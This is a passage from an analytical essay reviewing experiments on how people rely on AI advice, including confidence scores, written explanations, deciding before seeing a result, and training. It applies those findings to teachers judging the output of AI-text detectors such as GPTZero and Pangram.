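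$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-p)(1-2w).$$

With an accuracy of 72.5%, agreement of 78.7% and $p = 0.87$, $w$ comes to about 74%, which means people accepted about 74% of the machine's wrong labels even though they could see the influential words. They accepted about 79% of its right labels. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the labels at random would have scored 71.2%, so people's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones added only about one point to their accuracy.

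The significance tests also give little support to the idea that the highlights revealed errors. The gap between right and wrong labels was statistically significant in only two of the five conditions, the statement of accuracy and a heatmap that highlighted words at random. Random highlights contain no information about the machine's mistakes, so the gap with random highlights must have come from people's own reading of the reviews, or from chance. People still accepted significantly more labels with random highlights than with the label alone.

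Zhang and colleagues' reading therefore fits the heatmap result better. However, people can accept both right and wrong labels more often while getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones, so a rise in both does not prove that an aid failed.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data to separate two ways of losing accuracy. Suppose a reader and a detector disagree about 20 texts, and the detector is right about 16 of them. Always following it scores 16, and choosing perfectly between the two answers scores 20. The reader follows the detector on 14 texts and is right on 11 of those. On the other six she keeps her own answer and is right once, for a total of 12. If she had followed the detector equally often but on the best 14 texts, she would have scored 18. Write $R = 20$ for perfect choice, $R_0 = 16$ for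 the better fixed policy, $R_m = 18$ for the best score at her level of reliance and $B = 12$ for her actual score. Then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} = 0.5, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0} = 1.5.$$

Most of her loss comes from following the detector on the wrong texts, and less of it from following it too seldom.

In Lai and Tan's data, people in every condition did worse than they would have by always following the machine. Even always choosing the better of the human and machine answers would have improved very little on the machine alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and a machine can do better together than either alone.

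They also found that the heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance losses, but that people with the statement had a smaller discrimination loss. This is puzzling because the same 87% appeared beside every label, so it could not help people identify the wrong ones. People who know that a machine is usually right may overrule it only when they have a strong reason, but the study did not test this.

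A bare percentage can also mislead. Lai and Tan told other groups that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even the 50% claim, which is chance level for two labels, led people to accept more labels than no claim did. When the researchers added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", acceptance fell by about 10% and was no longer measurably different from acceptance without a claim. A detector's maker could easily use this wording.

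### The same reviews with money at stake

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) chose reviews on which half of a classifier's labels were wrong, so that the classifier would not be more accurate than the participants. They had 302 people judge 24 hotel reviews each, before and after seeing the label. One group saw only the labels, another also saw LIME word highlights, and the third saw reasons from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to explain whichever label the classifier had given.

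People shown ChatGPT's reasons were more accurate than either other group (both p < 0.001, without correction for multiple tests). This is surprising because ChatGPT generated its reasons without information about how the classifier worked and would have produced arguments for the opposite label just as readily. It may be easier to make a convincing case for a true label. If so, an unfaithful explanation can sometimes help people spot errors. However, Haduong and Smith describe the gain as marginal, and in their statistical model, explanations were associated with lower relative self-reliance and had no clear effect on relative AI reliance.

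LIME highlights lowered relative AI reliance in Haduong and Smith's study, but raised it in an earlier study by Schemmer and colleagues with similar participants, interface and classifier. Haduong and Smith suggest that people lost trust when they saw words such as "is" marked as signs of a genuine review.

Each participant judged some of the reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for a correct answer, and a second rule also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one. Under the second rule, participants spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Among those who saw ChatGPT's reasons, relative AI reliance fell by 5% and relative self-reliance by 8%.

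Under the third rule, participants earned the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, and with ChatGPT's reasons both ratios fell significantly. Haduong and Smith attribute this to rushing and to greater dependence on the AI. One participant "just went with it" when the timer was running. But dependence can't be the whole explanation, because people who simply deferred to the AI would have switched to correct advice more often.

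### What carries over to AI-text detection

The results are most likely to apply where readers can check the evidence about as well as the participants could. *To Err Is AI! (2024)*, an experiment on debugging a review classifier, gave participants a list of cues. Fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and to use more superlatives, while genuine ones include more about the size and location of the rooms. A reader can see at once whether a review mentions a husband, but can't verify that this makes it fake. Many signs of AI writing are like this, including frequent use of "moreover" and very even paragraphs. By contrast, a teacher can look up a reference that a detector flags as nonexistent, and these experiments provide little information about evidence of that kind.

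The cues for spotting fake reviews don't carry over to AI-text detection, because people wrote the fake reviews. Some of Haduong and Smith's participants seem to have forgotten this. Eight "tried to feel human emotions" in the text, and one looked for typos "to detect human reviews", which would both make more sense for finding AI-generated text.

The size of the machine's advantage matters at least as much. The strongest detectors now outperform most readers by a wide margin on ordinary English prose, so judging designs by accuracy alone could again favour whichever ones make people defer. In Bao and colleagues' study, people shown both explanations switched to the right answer about 5 points more often than people shown none when the AI was right, but kept their own answer about 15 points less often when it was wrong. If the groups started out equally accurate and people behaved the same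 way with a better AI, showing both would produce more right answers than showing none once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Above about 87%, it would also beat showing rewrites alone, despite the much higher overreliance.

Even with an excellent detector, a teacher can sometimes do better than always deferring to it. Schemmer and colleagues note that people may learn to recognise systematic errors but not random ones. If a detector's errors were all random, a teacher could do no better than always follow it or always ignore it, whichever was right more often. But detectors make some systematic errors, for example on human drafts that a language model has lightly edited, and a teacher who has seen the draft could catch these. Experienced readers of AI text may also be close enough to the detector's accuracy to correct it.

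A third condition is whether the reader has other writing by the same person. Bao and colleagues' participants always had a sample from each candidate, on the same topic as the mystery post. A teacher who has kept a student's earlier essays may have only essays on other subjects, written before the student improved. A language model can also write in many styles, so no single sample can represent "AI writing" as the second candidate. A detector could still show how a model would rewrite a passage and how the student might have written it, based on her earlier work. It is unknown whether this would help teachers, and the comparison would not work if the student had asked the model to imitate her.

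These experiments resemble teachers' use of AI-text detectors least in the consequences of a false accusation. In the authorship puzzles, participants accuse no one, and all wrong answers are equally bad. Calling a review fake is an accusation, but the reviewer never hears of it. Haduong and Smith's 80-cent penalty was the same for both kinds of mistake, and it made people slower but no more accurate. So teachers might not judge a detector's results better just because more is at stake. Fear of accusing an innocent student might only make them reject more flags, including correct ones. An experiment could come closer to their situation by deducting, say, a dollar for each human text that a participant calls AI-generated and 20 cents for each AI text missed. It could also report the two kinds of error separately.

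## Experiments on confidence scores and written explanations

Most of the controlled evidence on confidence scores and written explanations comes from tasks other than AI-text detection, such as predicting incomes, recognising cities in photographs and answering exam questions. How much of it applies to detectors depends on what people in each task knew and could check.

### Confidence scores that match the machine's accuracy

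Zhang and colleagues asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with the same age or occupation earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction first and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, for instance that the model was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy.

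When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score chose the AI's prediction more often than those who didn't. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it slightly less often. Participants who saw no scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide, before seeing the AI's prediction, whether to hand over a case. Seeing the scores made participants' trust better calibrated but did not make their final answers more accurate.

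Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose someone uses the score as well as possible, following the AI at the confidence levels where it is more accurate than she is and keeping her own answer at the others. Her accuracy is then

$$\sum_k w_k \max(h_k, p_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of cases at confidence level $k$, $h_k$ is her own accuracy on them and $p_k$ is the AI's. In the income task, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI did better at every confidence level, even the lowest. The best policy was therefore to follow the AI every time, whatever the score. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Where the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change.

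Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from it and telling those participants that they had done so. This did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI. The advantage was small, since hiding that fact lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The same arithmetic applies to a teacher using GPTZero, which reports an error rate of around 10% for its "moderately confident" results. If that rate holds for her students' essays, replacing those results with her own judgement would help only if she were right more than 90% of the time. The German lecturers described earlier recognised about 60% of texts. She can still use the label to decide when to ask for a student's drafts.

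Unlike a confidence score, an explanation could show which results are wrong among those with the same score. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave nine participants bar charts of SHAP values instead of confidence scores. The participants relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level, much like those who saw only its prediction, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine participants are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

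Still, the researchers' account of the failure is plausible. A reader could work out the AI's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means the AI was unsure. People without training in machine learning may instead have checked whether the longest bar made sense. Marital status is a sensible reason to predict a high income, but it would appear in both confident and unconfident predictions.

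### Scores that are too high or too low

A detector's confidence percentages may not match its accuracy well, for instance when AI essays are rarer than in the texts used to calibrate it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied how such mismatches affected people who had to say whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their own.

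The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for all three groups of 42 people. Only its average confidence differed, at 70% for one group, 80% for another (overconfident) and 60% for the third (underconfident). In the first experiment, nobody gave participants feedback or told them whether the scores were accurate. After ten practice photographs, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one had noticed the problem. Most thought the scores were about right.

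They then judged 30 more photographs. The researchers' "disuse rate" counts every correct suggestion that a person didn't switch to, even when they had already given that answer, so it differs from the underreliance rate. But we can convert the published rates and accuracy gains into average counts per person if we assume that people who changed their answer changed it to the AI's. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the researchers told another 126 people about the miscalibration.

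| AI's average confidence | Told how accurate the scores were? | Mistakes corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net gain out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% (too low) | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

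Without a warning, people with the overconfident AI abandoned more right answers without correcting more mistakes. People with the underconfident AI corrected about two fewer mistakes each. Both groups gained much less from the AI's help. Every group saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show whether accurate scores are better than no scores.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also marked each practice answer and reported the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those warned about overconfidence abandoned half as many right answers as before, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The warning replaced some overreliance with underreliance, so their net gain hardly changed.

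People warned that the AI was underconfident had good reason to rely on it more, because it was more accurate than its confidence scores indicated. They corrected slightly more mistakes than people without the warning, but the difference could be due to chance, and they corrected far fewer than people with the well-calibrated AI.

The likely reason is that people who learned to distrust the scores came to distrust the answers too. On a seven-point scale, trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4 among people warned about overconfidence and 5.2 among those not warned. For underconfidence, the figures were 4.4 and 5.0. Seeing the AI make mistakes in practice can't explain this, because people with the well-calibrated AI got the same kind of feedback and their trust was about as high as it was without feedback. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social standards, so an overconfident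 AI seems arrogant and an underconfident one incompetent.

The wording may also have contributed. The warning about overconfidence described an AI that reported 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from every score would have read the average of 80% as 60%, which is below the 65% that people typically achieved alone. But this can't explain the underconfidence group, whose example should have led them to add 20 points.

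Li and colleagues consider accurate scores the real solution, although they still think users should know when scores are wrong. For a detector, making scores accurate would mean adjusting the percentage to the base rate at the teacher's school instead of printing a caution beside it.

Confidence expressed in words can also mislead people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a scripted AI. The AI was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight puzzles where the label fit the answer (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was reversed.

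This is a harsher test than ordinary miscalibration, in which scores still carry some information. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap. Still, people who started with a wrong answer switched more often than not when the AI offered the right one with high confidence, and mostly kept their mistake when it did so with low confidence. Participants barely noticed which labels were misleading, rating the advice 2.2 out of 4 for usefulness when the labels were reliable and 2.1 when they were not.

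### Written reasons that persuaded and written reasons that helped

Two experiments from spring 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about written explanations. Palod and colleagues used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school, expecting that they could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw a language model's answers to eight problems, with half of the answers wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the model was right.

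The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other four also saw one of these: the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
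| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest among people who saw arguments both for and against an answer. They accepted 19% fewer wrong answers and 9% fewer right ones than people who saw only the argument for it. General caution could have caused both drops, but false trust fell because acceptance of wrong answers dropped more.

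Palod and colleagues compare these two-sided explanations to peer review, in which an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before making a decision. I think the objections probably accounted for most of the effect. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so a favourable argument is weak evidence that the answer is right. An objection can point to a real error if the answer is wrong, but the model has to invent an error if the answer is right. If readers can sometimes tell real errors from invented ones, the objections give them information that the favourable argument lacks. A group that saw only objections would have tested this.

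However, the evidence for the advantage is weak. The two groups' false trust differs by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points even if we treat every judgement as independent. The 11-point difference in wrong answers accepted has a standard error of about 7 points. The result justifies testing two-sided explanations again with more people.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit. They split 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question sets out a short argument and asks, for example, which of four statements would weaken it. ChatGPT-5 answered six questions correctly and four incorrectly.

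| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | AI errors recovered | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

To recover from an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and pick the right one. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did this on 38 of 80 occasions, compared with 22 of 80 for those who saw the answer alone. They also followed the AI's right answers more often, so they can't simply have become more trusting or more suspicious. They were the only group to beat the AI's own 60% accuracy, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

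The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. The 20-point difference in recovery has a standard error of about 7.5 points if the answers are independent, and more if they are not.

The probabilities did not help, which fits the research on miscalibrated scores. ChatGPT-5 generated them when prompted for a probability, and it often gave a very high one to a wrong answer.

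### Whether readers could check the reasons

The disagreement could arise because written reasons help when readers can check them against the problem itself, even if they couldn't solve it. To take an invented example, an explanation for a law-school question might say that an option is irrelevant because the argument never mentions cost. The student can check this by rereading the argument. To check a line of working in an exam-level physics problem, a reader has to know whether the formula applies, and Palod and colleagues chose participants who mostly wouldn't know this.

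Palod and colleagues' data allow a rough test. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. If checking matters, explanations should help the middle group most, because they probably know enough to follow the working but not enough to do without it. The table shows how much more accurate people were with each explanation than with the answer alone.

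| Explanation | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | +16.6 points | +10.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | +14.3 points | +12.2 points |
| Argument for | +13.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | +4.4 points | +10.3 points |

Three of the four explanations fit the prediction. The summary doesn't, though it may have left out the steps a reader would need to check. Among people who said they knew the solution, no group did better than those who saw only the answer, who were right 80% of the time. The groups were small and based on people's own estimates of their ability, so these results give the hypothesis only modest support.

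Other results from Cohen and colleagues count against at least the simple form of the idea that explanations help when readers can check them. They also gave people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. A reader can check a reason such as "each row adds one triangle" by counting, yet written explanations didn't help. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either written reasons or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, though the explanation raised their confidence.

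In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who saw written reasons recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors on such puzzles. This was the lowest rate of any group, but the groups did not differ significantly.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning sentences back into shapes takes effort. If so, an explanation must be easy to check, not just possible to check. Earlier experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues support this. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* summarises them as showing that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Overreliance fell when explanations were easier to understand, and people used explanations more when correct answers earned more. However, Haduong and Smith's penalty for mistakes had little effect on accuracy.

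The expert explanations are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They concerned the same law-school questions, so students could presumably check them just as well, but accuracy was only 55.5%. A difference in coverage may explain this. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, including how it related to the argument. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to justify only the best choice. Readers who see something about every option can compare them and may find a stronger case for another one. The arguments for and against in the exam study gave readers a similar chance, which may be why they did relatively well.

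Checking and coverage probably work together, because a student who rejects the AI's answer still has to find a better one. But these experiments differ in their tasks, models, participants and explanations, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause. A better test would keep the questions and explanations the same and vary what readers can use to check them. For instance, one group could see the full argument beside the explanation and another only the four options.

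### Can a reader check that a phrase "sounds generated"?

None of these participants had to judge who wrote a text, so any conclusion about a detector's written reasons, such as TELL's, is an inference. By reading carefully, a student can often check both the fact an explanation cites about a law-school question and the reasoning from it. In detection, a reader can usually check only whether the text contains the cited feature, such as the mention of a husband in a hotel review, and not whether that feature supports the verdict.

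In an invented example, a detector flags every essay that contains the phrase "a rich tapestry" and gives the phrase as its explanation. A school has 100 AI-generated essays and 900 human ones, and the phrase appears in 30% of the AI essays and 10% of the human ones, so the detector flags 30 AI essays and 90 human ones. A teacher who checks the explanation will find the phrase in all 120, so her check can't help her tell the 90 false accusations from the 30 correct results.

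To judge how much weight to give a phrase the detector cites, a teacher needs to know how much more common it is in AI essays than in human ones. In this example it is three times as common, which raises the probability of AI authorship from 10% to only 25%. She can't get either rate from the essay itself. If she has marked hundreds of essays on the subject, she may have some idea how often her students use the phrase, but she is less likely to know how often a current model does. A detector could show both rates beside its reason, but she would have to take them on trust, as she does the score.

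The explanation "This phrase sounds generated" is even harder to check, because it doesn't name a feature to look for. The teacher can only judge whether the phrase sounds generated to her, and she has just read that a detector flagged it. This explanation resembles the one-sided arguments in the exam study, which made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

Some of the reasons a detector gives are much easier to check than others. If an essay still contains a chatbot's offer to make the conclusion more formal, a teacher can see it and doesn't need statistics to know that students rarely write such a sentence themselves. But evidence this plain is probably rare, and anyone who proofreads can remove it.

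Reasons against the detector's result might help more often, because a teacher has information about her students and classes that the detector lacks. A detector could report that an essay's even paragraph lengths point to AI, while a reference to Tuesday's class discussion points to a person. The teacher can't easily judge the paragraph lengths, but she was there on Tuesday and knows whether the essay describes the discussion correctly. A correct description wouldn't prove that the student wrote the essay, because the student could have given a chatbot notes from the class. An experiment could test whether such reasons help by asking teachers to judge results for their own students' essays, with reasons on one side or on both.

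## Procedures, training and the reviewer's role

A school that can't change what a detector shows can still have its teachers judge an essay before they open the detector's report, let them practise on the detector's mistakes, or teach them to recognise AI text themselves. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, but not with teachers using an AI-text detector, so applying the results to schools takes some interpretation.

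### Deciding before seeing the result

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each explanation an AI gives. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow it. The mere presence of an explanation can improve this impression. A procedure that interrupts this habit might make people read the explanations.

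In one study, 199 crowd workers saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one. Two groups saw the suggestions immediately. Before seeing a suggestion, a third group had to make their own choice, a fourth had to wait 30 seconds, and a fifth had to click a button. A sixth group worked without the AI.

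People who met an obstacle followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestions immediately, but they still followed some on meals where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't, so a school that introduced such obstacles might mostly help teachers who already think hard about each result.

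Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that deciding before seeing an AI's prediction made overreliance worse. Their 298 online participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. For each of 15 second-year students, they saw a table of grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. In one group, 152 participants saw its prediction at once, while the other 146 answered before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right.

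In the researchers' statistical model, deciding first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Someone who would otherwise accept a given wrong prediction half the time would accept it about 61% of the time after deciding first. People who decided first may also have accepted more predictions overall, but the increase was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Explanations had no clear effect on overreliance under either procedure. Final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's, and the first answers of people who decided first were right 67% of the time.

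Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's advice afterwards. Another possible explanation is the number of options. With only two, a wrong first answer always matches a wrong prediction. Someone who expects a student to graduate, and then sees that the AI predicts the same, has little reason to think again. Buçinca and colleagues' participants chose from lists of about ten ingredients, so a wrong first choice would often have differed from a wrong suggestion, which could have prompted them to reconsider. A detector that labels texts "AI" or "human" has only two options, like the student task.

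That could explain why deciding first didn't help, but not why it did harm. For that, we would need to know how often participants abandoned right answers and how often the AI confirmed wrong ones, but Spillner and colleagues report only a combined rate of switching. The result also rests on four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, so one or two unusual students could have had a large influence. The earlier result in favour of thinking first came from comparing all three obstacles, as a group, against the ordinary designs, so it is not evidence for deciding first alone.

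Professionals may behave differently. Spillner and colleagues summarise an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists who made a decision before seeing the AI's result agreed with it less often than those who saw it at once. The lower agreement doesn't by itself show that these radiologists judged better.

The order of steps also changed how explanations affected trust. The figures are averages on a five-point scale.

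| Procedure | Trust without explanations | Trust with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the prediction at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Decided first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust only among people who decided before seeing the detector's report. The change in trust within each group could be due to chance (the standard errors are about 0.1), but the difference between the two changes was statistically significant. Most experiments on reliance have people answer first, so a finding that highlights raise trust may not apply to a teacher who opens the report straight away.

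Participants' trust in the AI correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they accepted its predictions, accounting for about 6% of the variation between people. Those who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but didn't rely on it more. A school that surveys its teachers about their trust in a detector will learn little about how they act on its flags.

Spillner and colleagues suggest asking users for a first decision of their own only when the AI has low confidence. With a detector, that would spare teachers the extra step on most essays, but nobody knows whether it would reduce overreliance on the detector for the rest.

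### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Teachers might do better if they knew what kinds of mistakes a detector makes. *To Err Is AI!* tried to teach people about a classifier's mistakes through a debugging exercise, using the hotel-review task. The 234 participants judged ten reviews with the classifier's help, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. In the middle eight, 177 of them did the exercise. They corrected the classifier's word highlights and said whether its label was right, then learned whether they had judged the label correctly and which highlights they had missed. The other 57 judged the eight reviews without feedback.

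| Among people who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) | 38% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 64% | 61% |

The exercise did not improve appropriate reliance. People became less willing to accept correct advice and no better at rejecting wrong advice. The classifier was right about eight of the ten reviews in each set, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

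The choice of examples may have contributed. To give a balanced picture, the researchers chose eight practice reviews, four of which the classifier got wrong. This made it look much less accurate than it was on the other reviews. Participants already thought it was right on only about 60% of reviews, and the exercise did not correct that estimate. Relative AI reliance fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who saw the classifier's mistakes at the start of the exercise.

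The exercise may not have caused the decline, however. The changes did not differ significantly across the groups, including the one that received no feedback. Tiredness could have played a part, since participants took 51 minutes on average. The figures for resisting wrong advice are also very rough, because each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong labels.

A more basic problem is probably the content of the feedback, which compared the highlights with general guidelines for spotting fake reviews. A participant might learn that "Hotel" should have been neutral, which teaches something about fake reviews but little about which reviews the classifier gets wrong. An exercise for teachers could instead use a known weakness, such as some detectors' tendency to flag human drafts that AI has lightly edited. Trainers would have to say that they chose the errors deliberately and give the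 detector's usual error rate, or teachers might reject its correct results too.

### Learning to recognise AI text

Training people in the task itself has worked better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, the Czech experiment described earlier, each participant judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. Each pair contained two continuations of the same text, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o. One group learned after each pair whether they were right, while the other saw only their overall result at the end.

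The group with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, although nobody told them which features to look for. They also got better at recognising when they couldn't tell, which may be the more useful skill for someone working with a detector. A teacher who knows she is guessing about an essay can leave it to the detector and use her own judgement on essays where she has some evidence. The experiment didn't include a detector, so it didn't test whether people would divide the work this way.

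Teachers seldom get such feedback at work. If a student denies using AI, the teacher may never learn whether her suspicion was right, so a school would have to provide practice texts of known origin. Showing examples seems to help. An earlier experiment summarised by Milička and colleagues tried written instructions, examples with commentary and labelled pairs, and only the examples produced a significant improvement. Practice with pairs may be easier than the real task, because a teacher usually has one essay and nothing to compare it with.

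Some people have already learned to recognize AI text by using language models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* compared five people who often used language models for writing with four who didn't. On a first set of 60 articles, the frequent users caught 93% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The others caught 57% and wrongly flagged 52%, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4, so a school could not find its best readers by asking teachers how sure they are.

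The five frequent users went on to judge 300 articles in all, half of them AI-generated. The later sets included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and some that the researchers paraphrased or asked a model to "humanize" to evade detection.

| | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
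| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about one article. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article. A school would struggle to have five experts read every essay, but it might have them read an essay that is going to a hearing.

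Individual readers were less dependable. Reader 3 caught at least 87% of the articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the humanized ones. This reader had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author, and the researchers gave no feedback to correct this. A reader's skill at spotting AI text can go out of date when a new model appears, just as a detector can.

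### When a good reader should overrule the detector

A reader with this kind of skill can be right to overrule a detector, but it depends on the direction of the disagreement and on the base rate. Let $s_R$ and $f_R$ be the reader's detection and false-positive rates and $s_D$ and $f_D$ the detector's, with base rate $b$. If she thinks that a text is AI-generated and the detector's result is "human", then the odds that it is AI-generated are

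$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s_R}{f_R} \times \frac{1-s_D}{1-f_D},$$

provided that the two make their mistakes independently. If she thinks that the text is human and the detector's result is "AI", the odds are

$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-s_R}{1-f_R} \times \frac{s_D}{f_D}.$$

The next table applies these formulas to Reader 1 and to the average of the four inexperienced readers, using GPTZero's rates from the same study.

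| Disagreement | Chance of AI authorship if half the texts are AI-generated | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 "AI", GPTZero "human" | 68% | 19% |
| Reader 1 "human", GPTZero "AI" | 82% | 34% |
| Inexperienced reader "AI", GPTZero "human" | 14% | 2% |
| Inexperienced reader "human", GPTZero "AI" | 99% | 93% |

The inexperienced readers should always accept GPTZero's result, but Reader 1 should sometimes overrule it when she disagrees. Where half the texts are AI-generated, she should overrule a "human" result, because a text she thinks is AI-generated probably is. Where only 10% are AI-generated, she should accept a "human" result but overrule an "AI" one, which could save a student from a false accusation.

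These figures are only illustrations. GPTZero wrongly flagged just one of the 150 human articles, so its true false-positive rate could easily be several times higher or lower, and the inexperienced readers saw only the first and easiest set. A reader's disagreement is also a weaker reason to overrule the strongest current detectors. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, its flag would still be about 97% likely to be right after Reader 1 disagreed, even if only 10% of texts were AI-written. To overrule such a detector, a teacher would need evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, or a reason to think that the usual error rate doesn't apply to this writer.

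The assumption of independent mistakes may also fail. Suppose a teacher notices that an essay's paragraphs are all the same length, and the detector then flags the essay. She may count the flag as a second piece of evidence even though the detector reacted to the same pattern. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this error among professional radiologists, who treated an AI's predictions as if they were independent of what the radiologists already knew. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance, but contextual information did.

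### Teachers who let a harsh grade stand

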